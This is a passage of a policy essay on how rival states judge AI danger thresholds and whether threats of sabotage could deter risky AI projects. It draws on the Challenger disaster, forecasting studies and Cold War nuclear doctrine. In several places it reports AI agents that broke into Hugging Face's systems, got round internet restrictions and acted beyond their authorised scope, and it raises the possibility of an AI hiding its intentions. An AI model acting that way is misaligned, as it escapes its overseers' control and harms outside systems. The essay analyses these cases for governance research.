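This assumes that danger is equally likely to begin at any level. A government that thought most of the danger lay at low levels could reasonably relax once it had passed them. It could also relax about a system it had run safely for a long time. If each month of running the same system carries the same unknown risk, and every value of that risk seems equally likely at first, then after n safe months the chance of disaster in the next month is 1/(n + 2). That is 10% after eight safe months and 1% after 98. But a more capable successor is a different system, so the old system's record is useful only to the extent that the two are alike.

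A quiet record is also weaker evidence of safety if failures can go unnoticed, since an AI that hid its intentions would leave the same record as a harmless one. In the running illustration, B puts the risk at 40% when A's project reaches 77.5. A quiet year at that level would reduce B's estimate to zero if B thinks any loss of control would be obvious at once, but only to 25% if it thinks half of such failures would still be hidden by the end of the year.

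### When warnings become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a different way for limits to rise in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had assumed in the design that hot gas would not damage the rings, but they found damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. As more damaged rings came back from successful flights, the engineers came to expect damage. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that the weather was too cold for the seals, and their managers overruled them.

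Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The people involved mostly followed their organisation's rules, and each decision seemed reasonable given the one before. She did not think they had knowingly gambled with lives.

A government updates soundly if it says beforehand what signs it would expect to see near the threshold, looks for them, doesn't find them and so raises its estimate of the threshold. In normalisation, the government finds the signs but decides that they mean something else. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because in both cases the estimate rises and no disaster has happened.

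The warning sign in the earlier example appears 50% of the time if a project has passed the threshold and 5% of the time if it hasn't. A initially puts the risk at about 1%. One sign should raise that estimate to 11%, a second to 55% and a third to 92%, if the signs are independent. If A instead dismisses each sign as an engineering mistake, its estimate stays at about 1%.

Some warnings are mistakes, and a government that could never reclassify one would eventually halt every project. A reasonable safeguard is to require anyone who dismisses a warning to predict what will happen if they are right, and to let someone outside the project check the prediction.

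People inside one organisation can also draw very different conclusions from the same record. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

### How the laboratories' limits moved

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI seems to have changed its mind mostly because it learned more, since it had named the danger in advance, moved in small steps and watched for the harm. But nine months is a short trial, and because the fear concerned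 misuse, the episode reveals little about how capable an AI must be before people lose control of it.

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* counts more than 30,000 signatories, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company less than four months later. The leading laboratories did not pause, and people have since used far more capable models without losing control of the world. Anyone who placed the danger threshold just above GPT-4 should have raised their estimate. The letter asked for time to agree on safety rules without placing the threshold there, and a safe outcome doesn't show that the request was foolish.

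By 2026, laboratories had written their own thresholds. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A rival's progress doesn't show that AI is safer, and it doesn't improve anyone's safeguards. In this report's terms, Anthropic made its risk tolerance depend on the race. That is closer to drift than to learning. However, Anthropic announced the change, whereas people engaged in normalisation usually don't notice it.

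OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its scale, for cyber capabilities. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

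Unlike the shuttle engineers, who had relabelled their warning, OpenAI said the model had crossed the line, and then relied on restrictions to make the release acceptable. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had allowed it to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. That rating is not directly comparable with the newer one, which measures capability before safeguards. The release reflects better safeguards if the restrictions hold, but if users can get round them, OpenAI has accepted more risk. A rival government would struggle to tell which is true, because it can't test the restrictions as thoroughly as OpenAI can.

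### Evidence that fear is rising

The same companies also paused some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

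In September an OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

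Such sacrifices suggest real concern. They also show that a laboratory's written policy is a poor guide to what it will do. Someone in Beijing who had read Anthropic's February policy would not have predicted the company's pause that summer.

However, the pauses do not show that the companies lowered their estimates of the threshold. The companies were adding safeguards after particular failures, which is consistent with still expecting to control much more capable systems. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after its largest run resumed. That sequence fits the claim in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) that disasters short of extinction will not deter the race.

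*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a broader case that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites these polls:

- In a YouGov poll from 2023, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity.
- In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

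These polls show that concern is widespread, but not whether it is rising, because each asked a different question. Measuring a trend would require asking the same question in several years. None of the polls measured Chinese opinion, so they also can't show whether opinion in the two countries is moving together.

The paper also concludes from government action that the perceived harm of losing control of AI now drives state policy. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to share safety test results. The next month, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. The British and American governments founded AI safety institutes, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of them. The paper's conclusion was fair for 2023 and early 2024,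 but Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Government concern can fall as quickly as it rises, even when the evidence about AI is no more reassuring than before.

### Whether rivals learn the same thing

If two states see the same safe record, their estimates should move closer together. Suppose A's project reaches 77.5, and both states agree that people are fully in control and are uncertain only about the threshold. Both can then rule out every threshold below 77.5. B's expected threshold rises from 80 to 86.5. A already thought such low thresholds very unlikely, so its expected threshold rises only from 100 to 100.3. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 14.

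The dispute does not calm down. B now puts the risk of the next five points at 33%, up from only 2.4% when the project stood at 56.7, while A puts it at about 3%. If B still tolerates a 1% risk, its new stop line is 77.7, barely ahead of the project. However far A gets safely, B will want it to stop almost immediately.

In practice the two states don't see the same record, and neither sees a fair sample. A's laboratories observe thousands of uneventful runs, while B mostly hears about the successes that A's companies advertise and the failures they couldn't hide.

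A could publish its test results, but B would have to believe them. In the earlier example, a clean test reduced B's estimate from 40% to 26%, which was low enough that B would not strike. Now suppose B suspects that A would conceal half of its bad results. A report of a clean test then reduces B's estimate only to 34%, and B still strikes, even if the report is true.

Exchanging opinions instead of data would not avoid this problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the obstacles to sharing data can also prevent people from learning one another's honest estimates.

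Seeing more evidence does not always make people more confident. The heads of American AI companies who called for slower development have better access to test results than almost anyone.

### When sceptics and worriers debated at length

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published a direct test of whether discussion closes such gaps. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject.

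The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worrier spent 31. Participants debated online and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a near-permanent collapse of civilisation.

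The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Six worriers lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI, not to the debate. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

Their conditional forecasts suggest how experience might change their estimates. The table shows each group's median risk estimate if an event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't.

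| Event by 2030 | Worriers: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AIs kill people in two events of increasing size (one-hour forecast) | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| The same deaths (ten-minute forecast) | 37% / 23% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Leading AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

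The first event was the most likely to reduce disagreement, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. One such pair started 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the worrier would become much more afraid and the sceptic barely would. If evaluators found nothing, it would narrow to about 19 points.

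In the one-hour forecasts, deaths caused by AI would make sceptics more worried and worriers less worried, perhaps because worriers expected a strong public response. In the ten-minute forecasts, they would make both groups more worried. With so few participants, the difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone would draw the same lesson from a disaster.

Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. The worriers cared what AI safety researchers would conclude, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question said the researchers' conclusions would not affect their forecast at all. If governments behave similarly, reassurance from American scientists will do little to persuade the Chinese government unless Chinese scientists reach the same conclusion themselves.

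The two groups were much closer on whether AI would eventually do severe harm. Over the next thousand years, the median worrier put the chance of at least one very bad outcome at 40%, and the median sceptic at 30%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worriers expected this in 2045 and the sceptics in 2450. Their disagreement resembles one between two states that both accept the danger but differ on where it starts.

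Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly, so their result may exaggerate how stubborn people usually are. It also predates the AI break-ins of 2026. But a larger tournament in 2022 had a similar outcome. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side.

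Scientists who work with their opponents on other subjects do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses described some change in beliefs, 24% described none and 41% called the matter complicated. These results are self-reported. The scientists could also often run new experiments together, which nobody can do beyond the danger threshold.

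People who are new to the subject seem to change their estimates much more readily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a March 2026 discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. The audience was unusually receptive, since 96% agreed afterwards that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in an earlier survey of Harvard undergraduates. The study also could not show whether the change lasted. But if officials respond similarly, one government could become alarmed within weeks of taking the arguments seriously, while its rival has barely begun to consider them.

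## Whether states can recognise and announce a trigger for sabotage

To deter a rival by threatening sabotage, an alarmed government must choose a trigger that the rival knows about and that the government can detect. Choosing one would be difficult even if the two states agreed about where dangerous AI begins.

### What a usable trigger needs

David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions for deterring a rival's AI project, and three of them concern the trigger. It must be impossible to do the feared thing without crossing the line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. Barnett and Scher add a condition about time. States have to detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", which is how long it would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. A trigger is therefore usable if:

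- outsiders can observe it
- the rival knows about it in advance
- the feared outcome cannot happen without it
- it comes early enough to leave time for a response

Suppose a state needs eight weeks to notice a dangerous project, four to confirm it, and four to decide on an attack and carry it out. The state would finish its attack after 16 weeks, which is soon enough if the breakout time is a year but too late if it is ten weeks.

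The requirements for a trigger conflict. A large data centre is easy to see and takes a long time to build, but most data centres are harmless. Barnett and Scher suggest drawing a line at training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability, which is closer to the feared harm but harder to see from abroad. They leave open which activities could meet all the requirements.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

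The main candidate is an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja think a large one would clearly justify disruption.

A recursion is closely tied to the fear of domination, but less closely to loss of control. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of 25 researchers interviewed ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. But one thought that reaching such a milestone might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". And if control could fail in an ordinary training run, a rival could cause the catastrophe without starting a recursion.

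The word "fully" creates a loophole. Suppose AI systems do nine-tenths of a laboratory's research almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then runs about ten times as fast as before, which is the speedup in the original MAIM paper's example. Yet the laboratory could truthfully deny running a recursion, because people still do some of the work.

Abecassis describes a related problem, "salami slicing", in which a state can approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

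Seeing a recursion from outside would also be hard. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons in AI Frontiers:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are poor measures of progress, because better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American rivals.
- Progress may come in bursts that end before a foreign agency understands them.
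- Many laboratories do the work, including at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models.
- Spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology, so closer observation can itself raise tension.

Abecassis adds that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve it considerably after its main training. A foreign agency would be trying to learn something the laboratory doesn't know, and the agency may not get to see the model either. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to use AI that can do AI research only internally, and a fifth expected them to release it.

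Announcing a trigger is easier than recognising one, but the wording matters. Field and colleagues quote a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". If a laboratory's director approved a recursion, the laboratory would comply with that statement but still cross Hendrycks and Khoja's line.

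A rival also has to believe that the line marks a real danger. Researchers familiar with Chinese AI told Field and colleagues in 2025 that people there widely doubted an intelligence explosion was possible, though Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative. If Chinese officials shared that doubt, they might see an American warning about recursion as a pretext.

Abecassis mainly objects that the line comes too late. Once AI systems are capable of a recursion, acceptable work such as autonomous software development is only a short step from a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher think breakout times may then be very short even for a state with little computing power. They suggest that states might have to delete such systems and go back to weaker ones, though it would be hard to verify that a rival had done so.

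### The defence of recursion and of ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable line because, in most projections, it would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Arnold is less confident that rivals would have so long. He cites a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the transition to superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days.

Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the projections, AI may become dangerous before it becomes superintelligent. Suppose a recursion starts at a capability of 70 in the running illustration and gains five points a month for a year. Capability reaches state B's estimate of the danger threshold, 80, after two months, and state A's estimate, 100, after six. A state that needs 16 weeks to respond has enough time by A's estimate but not by B's. The trigger is therefore less useful to state B, which is the more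 cautious of the two and the more likely to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if recursion turns out to be too late a line, inspection and verification could help states commit to earlier ones with wider safety margins. According to the original MAIM paper, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand such inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat requires a line that the threatening state can monitor, and it can't monitor the line without the inspections. The state could instead threaten its rival's other assets until the rival allowed inspections, but he thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail.

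Abecassis prefers much earlier lines, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. These are easier to monitor and leave more time, though he accepts that they would delay some of AI's benefits. Disagreement about the danger can make a threat hard to believe. Suppose B draws its line at a capability of 50. A puts the risk there at less than one in three million, so B's demand looks absurd to A. Even B puts the risk at only about 0.1%, and it would consider a strike worthwhile only above 30%. A would have good reason to think B was bluffing, unless B could show that a later strike would no longer work.

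Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American officials have not said how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws constrain people with imprecise words like "reasonable", and tax law, which avoids such words, is particularly fragile. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. But they think states can start with a rough line and refine it through continuing talks, and that if talks fail, a state can use early, low-level sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far.

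One advantage of an ambiguous threat is that it might make A stop sooner. If B announced that it would strike at exactly 74.8, A could safely go to 74.7, although B would like it to stop at 56.7.

But these examples are weaker than they look. Nobody has blacked out the American power grid, but rivals would have had little reason to do so in peacetime even without a nuclear threat. The word "reasonable" works in law largely because a court decides what it means when people disagree. The United States and China have no such court, so each would decide for itself.

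### How a confident state reads a vague line

An ambiguous threshold for sabotage deters a state only if that state guesses the threshold is low. A state that thinks the danger from AI is remote will tend to guess the threshold is high.

Suppose B warns that it will act when A's project becomes "intolerably dangerous", by which it means a 30% risk of catastrophe. B believes the risk reaches 30% at 74.8. If A relies on its own beliefs to work out when B will act, it gets 94.8. A already plans to stop at 87.2, so the warning doesn't change its plans, and it will pass 74.8 without realising that it has triggered B's threat.

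The comparison with cyberattacks fails here. Both states would recognise a blackout and agree that it was harmful, so the state being deterred has to guess only how its rival would respond. With AI development, it also has to guess how dangerous its rival thinks the activity is.

Ambiguity deters A better if A recognises that it doesn't know where B's line is. If A thinks the line could lie anywhere from 60 to 100 with equal probability, a project that goes to 77.5 has a 44% chance of crossing it. In the earlier example, A stops once it puts the chance of a strike above about 30%, so it stops before 77.5. If A thinks the line lies between 75 and 100, the chance is 10%, so A goes ahead.

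Even the first result can fail if A advances in small steps. Suppose A starts with the wider range and gradually reaches 74 without being attacked. It can rule out every line below 74, so the chance that the next point crosses the line is about 4%. A careful government would add up the risks of all the steps it planned to take, but a laboratory that extends a project month by month may consider only the next one. B may regard its own silence as patience, but that silence makes A more confident until B attacks.

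B could avoid this by telling A the number and explaining that it reflects B's own estimate of the danger. A wouldn't have to agree with the estimate to respect the limit. But B would then give up the advantage of keeping A guessing, and A would still have to believe that B would enforce the limit.

### What an alarm is worth

Even when the line is clear, a state still has to work out whether its rival has crossed it. Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is running a recursion. Its intelligence agency would detect a real one 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if there were none.

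In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real recursion and the agency would detect 40 of them. In the other 950 it would raise 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be true, so an alarm means about a 30% chance that the rival is running a recursion. The table shows how this chance varies when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|
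| Original example | 30% |
| The agency detects every recursion | 34% |
| It raises false alarms 1% of the time | 81% |
| A second, independent source also raises an alarm | 77% |
| The state starts with a 1% suspicion | 7% |
| The state starts with a 20% suspicion | 67% |

Avoiding false alarms helps much more here than catching the last few real cases. The bottom two rows show that two governments could receive the same report and still reach very different conclusions.

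A cautious state may act on an alarm that has only a 30% chance of being correct. With the costs used earlier, a cyberattack that works 20% of the time is worth launching once B puts the risk of catastrophe above 25%, so a single alarm is enough if B believes that any recursion is certain to end in catastrophe. But about seven in ten of these attacks would hit a project that was not running a recursion, and A would call the attack aggression. A might say the same even if the alarm were correct, because it could sincerely consider its recursion safe.

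False alarms become more likely as a state watches more laboratories. If B watches a dozen innocent laboratories and each has an independent 10% chance of setting off an alarm, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. In Arnold's hypothetical example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

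Arnold points out that a state that waits for better information could be dominated by its rival if the alarm is true. He also fears a spiral in which each state thinks the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so tries to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM can deter anyone, since a threat tied to a particular activity works only if someone can see that activity.

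### Reading the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret an event even after it becomes public. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but the public did not know whose agents had carried it out until OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI itself had been slow to find out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from an OpenAI presentation. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials, learned that they had already been revoked, and only then realised that its own agents were the attackers. The Los Angeles Times instead reports that Hugging Face alerted OpenAI. In either version, if a foreign agency had asked OpenAI a few days earlier whether it was responsible, OpenAI could have wrongly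 denied it in good faith.

A rival could have read the event as an accident. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The breach could also have looked like a deliberate attack. The agents coordinated with one another and broke into another company's systems, as state hackers might. They had also entered other outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If one of those had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's explanation.

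The evidence for lost control came largely from OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the agents used unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and acted against the goals of their tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. OpenAI regained control, so the loss could be stopped or reversed, but a government watching in mid-July could not have been sure of that.

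Better evidence came on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune, OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so a suspicious rival could object that they had not investigated the earlier months. Accounts of the agents' purpose also differed. Fortune had written in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

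This was far more openness than a rival could expect from a secret military project. Even so, a government that had to decide within days would have had little information to base its decision on.

The attack would not have crossed a line drawn at recursion, because it happened during cybersecurity tests. But a state worried about loss of control would fear it much more than a well-supervised experiment in automated research. Such a state might want a trigger based on events like this one, perhaps an owner's failure to contain its agents within a set time. Such an event is easier to recognise than a level of capability, but it may come too late if the first serious escape is irreversible.

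### When sabotage looks like ordinary failure

Early sabotage can communicate a limit only if the target recognises it as sabotage. A general fear of losing its project may deter a state even if it doesn't know who would attack, but to communicate a limit, the attacker needs the target to know who sabotaged the project and why.

Suppose A's training run fails. A had put the chance of sabotage at 5%. Sabotaged runs fail 90% of the time, and other runs fail 20% of the time. A should now put the chance of sabotage at only about 19%, so it will probably look for a fault, repair it and carry on without having learned anything about where B draws the line.

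Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. In the exercises he has seen, players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. He calls this a limited sample, but it suggests that states may come to treat covert sabotage as a routine setback in research and keep their plans unchanged.

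Public threats can produce the opposite mistake, in which A takes a software fault for sabotage. If B's warnings lead A to expect sabotage with a probability of 30%, the same failure raises A's estimate to 66%, and A might then retaliate.

Even if state A correctly identifies sabotage, it may not know what provoked state B. A's AI project could have grown larger, become more autonomous and gained new cyber abilities in the same month. A might then reverse the wrong change, or decide that B objects to all of A's AI development and that no concession would help.

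B could privately admit the attack and explain the reason, but A would then know whom to retaliate against, which B acted covertly to avoid. It would be safer for B to warn A privately beforehand, naming the activity it objects to. If that activity then failed, A could infer that B was responsible and why, without a confession. The warning would also give A time to protect the project, so B's message would be clearer but its attack less effective.

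## What two Cold War disagreements about danger show

No government has admitted sabotaging a rival's AI project out of fear that humans would lose control of it, so evidence about how such disputes end has to come from disputes about older dangers. Two from the Cold War are similar enough to be useful. In one, American and Soviet officials disagreed for years about whether anyone could stop a nuclear war after the first few explosions. In the other, Washington considered destroying China's nuclear programme and raised the idea with Moscow, which did not share its alarm.

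### The American search for a nuclear war that could stop

The economist Thomas Schelling treated limited nuclear war as a form of bargaining. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that the main effect of a small nuclear strike might be to show the enemy that both sides were now closer to general war, which would give both a reason to settle. This works only if both sides recognise the same stopping point, which *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had argued must be conspicuous. Using no nuclear weapons is a conspicuous limit, but once each side has used a few, stopping at ten is no more obvious than stopping at twenty.

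American policy later moved towards this idea. If a president's only nuclear options were enormous attacks, the Soviet Union might doubt that he would ever use them to defend Europe. In January 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger announced that the United States would plan smaller strikes, and President Nixon signed a directive adopting this policy. The directive aimed to end any nuclear war early and at the lowest feasible level of fighting. Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in July 1980, kept the limited options. It also called for command systems that could survive a long war, and for the ability to attack Soviet leaders and their communications. Killing those leaders would conflict with the aim of keeping a war limited, because it would leave the United States with nobody to bargain with.

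Even Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, wrote in his January 1980 annual report that it was not at all clear that a first use of nuclear weapons, however selective, could stay limited.

### What Soviet leaders said and what they planned

Soviet leaders publicly denied that a nuclear war could be limited. In November 1981 Leonid Brezhnev told the West German magazine *Der Spiegel* that any nuclear war would inevitably become worldwide. The Soviet danger threshold was therefore a single nuclear explosion, while American planners hoped the threshold was much higher.

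The best evidence of what the Soviet side privately thought comes from interviews that Hines, Mishulovich and Shull collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. The interviewees were former officers and analysts, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been chief of the General Staff. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet leaders recognised that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparations to fight one. In one story from the interviews, Brezhnev took part in a 1972 exercise in which a simulated American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens. He trembled when he had to press a button for a practice launch, and asked his defence minister to confirm that it was an exercise.

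The interviews make it hard to dismiss Soviet fear as propaganda. But a leader can know that an all-out war would be ruinous and still think a small one might stay small, so Brezhnev's terror doesn't show whether he thought a war could be limited. The old soldiers interviewed after the Soviet Union collapsed may also have wanted to appear more sensible than they had been.

War plans are better evidence on that question. A Czechoslovak plan from 1964, later published by the historian Petr Luňák, called for Warsaw Pact troops to reach Lyon in nine days, supported by 131 nuclear missiles and bombs. The planners were not looking for an early point at which to stop. But Soviet staffs studied more selective strikes later in the Cold War, so by the 1980s the public claim that no limit was possible was probably firmer than private opinion.

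### Why control might fail

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, gave the best-known technical argument against limited nuclear war in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1981). Leaders who want to stop a war need to know what has happened and communicate with their own forces and the enemy. Ball thought the systems for this were much more fragile than the weapons. Nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that can disable electronics, and submarines are hard to contact even in peacetime. Airborne command posts were supposed to survive an attack, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*, they could operate for only about three days because crews would tire, engines would run out of oil and the landing fields would probably be gone.

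In 1980, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London estimated that leaders would probably lack the information needed for full control after 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, according to the newspaper report *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the failure could be abrupt. Suppose a ceasefire requires each side to do three things: find out what has been hit, contact its own forces and get a message to the other side. If each of these six steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six work 53% of the time. If damage lowers each step's success rate to 70%, all six work only 12% of the time.

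Ball concluded that this danger would deter leaders from starting even a limited nuclear war. That may be true of leaders who believe him, but fragile command systems could also make a leader act sooner. Carter (1985), in *Scientific American*, described fears that an attack on American commanders might prevent any retaliation, and that the United States was relying on launching its land-based missiles while an attack was under way. In *Strategic Command and Control* (Brookings), Bruce Blair complained that strategists had spent 25 years worrying about whether weapons would survive an attack and had neglected the systems for commanding them.

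### What is known about Proud Prophet

Many accounts of this debate cite Proud Prophet, a secret American war game from June 1983 for which Schelling helped devise scenarios. The most influential account is in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part as a chronicler. He writes that the American side in the game tried limited nuclear strikes, the Soviet side answered with an enormous attack, and half a billion people died in the first exchanges.

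This evidence is thin. The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report on the game. According to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, accounts rest mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game, and a newspaper article by William Langewiesche. A book passage quoted in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* describes many scenarios, some with NATO's nuclear forces and some without, some calm and some panicked. It is hard to know how much depended on the scenario. More importantly, Americans played the Soviet side, so the game showed how Americans expected Soviet leaders to behave.

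War games like this don't always end in total destruction. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) describes a later study that played out a war between the United States and China 15 times, and three of the games ended in general nuclear war. Those results don't show how often limited strikes escalate, because the study aimed to find out what made nuclear use more likely in the first place. The players also left out ethics and broader politics.

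### What the disagreement did

Soviet pessimism about keeping a nuclear war limited may have deterred both sides. Whether a limited war stays limited depends partly on what the enemy does, so a state that believes limits are impossible can make its belief come true. An American planner might think that command systems have a 90% chance of surviving a small exchange, but see only a 20% chance that Moscow would answer a small strike with a small one. He would then give the war at most an 18% chance of staying limited. If Moscow shared his confidence and he therefore raised his estimate of a small response to 80%, that maximum would be 72%. He can reject the Soviet theory of escalation and still fear what Soviet commanders would do because they believe it.

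Brown's doubts fit this explanation, and so does neither side having used a nuclear weapon. But peace would also have been likely if the two governments had agreed. Suppose peace had a 95% chance if Soviet pessimism deterred both sides, and an 80% chance if American confidence was making war more likely. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should favour the first by only 54% to 46% after seeing the peace.

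The second explanation is that belief in control tempted the United States. American governments did spend heavily on accurate missiles and on command systems for a long war, and Soviet officers may have seen this as preparation to fight one. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. However, the KGB feared a massive first strike more than a small one, and it had other reasons for alarm. Smaller options are not known to have brought any American president close to ordering a strike after 1974. But few crises after that date would have tested the temptation, so this record is only mildly reassuring.

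Both governments also had reasons to take these positions whether or not they believed them. The Warsaw Pact had more conventional forces in Europe, and NATO relied on the threat to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing. By denying that a nuclear war could be kept limited, Moscow made that threat look suicidal. When Brezhnev spoke to *Der Spiegel*, he was also trying to turn West Germans against new American missiles. To reassure its allies, Washington needed to sound willing to use a few nuclear weapons.

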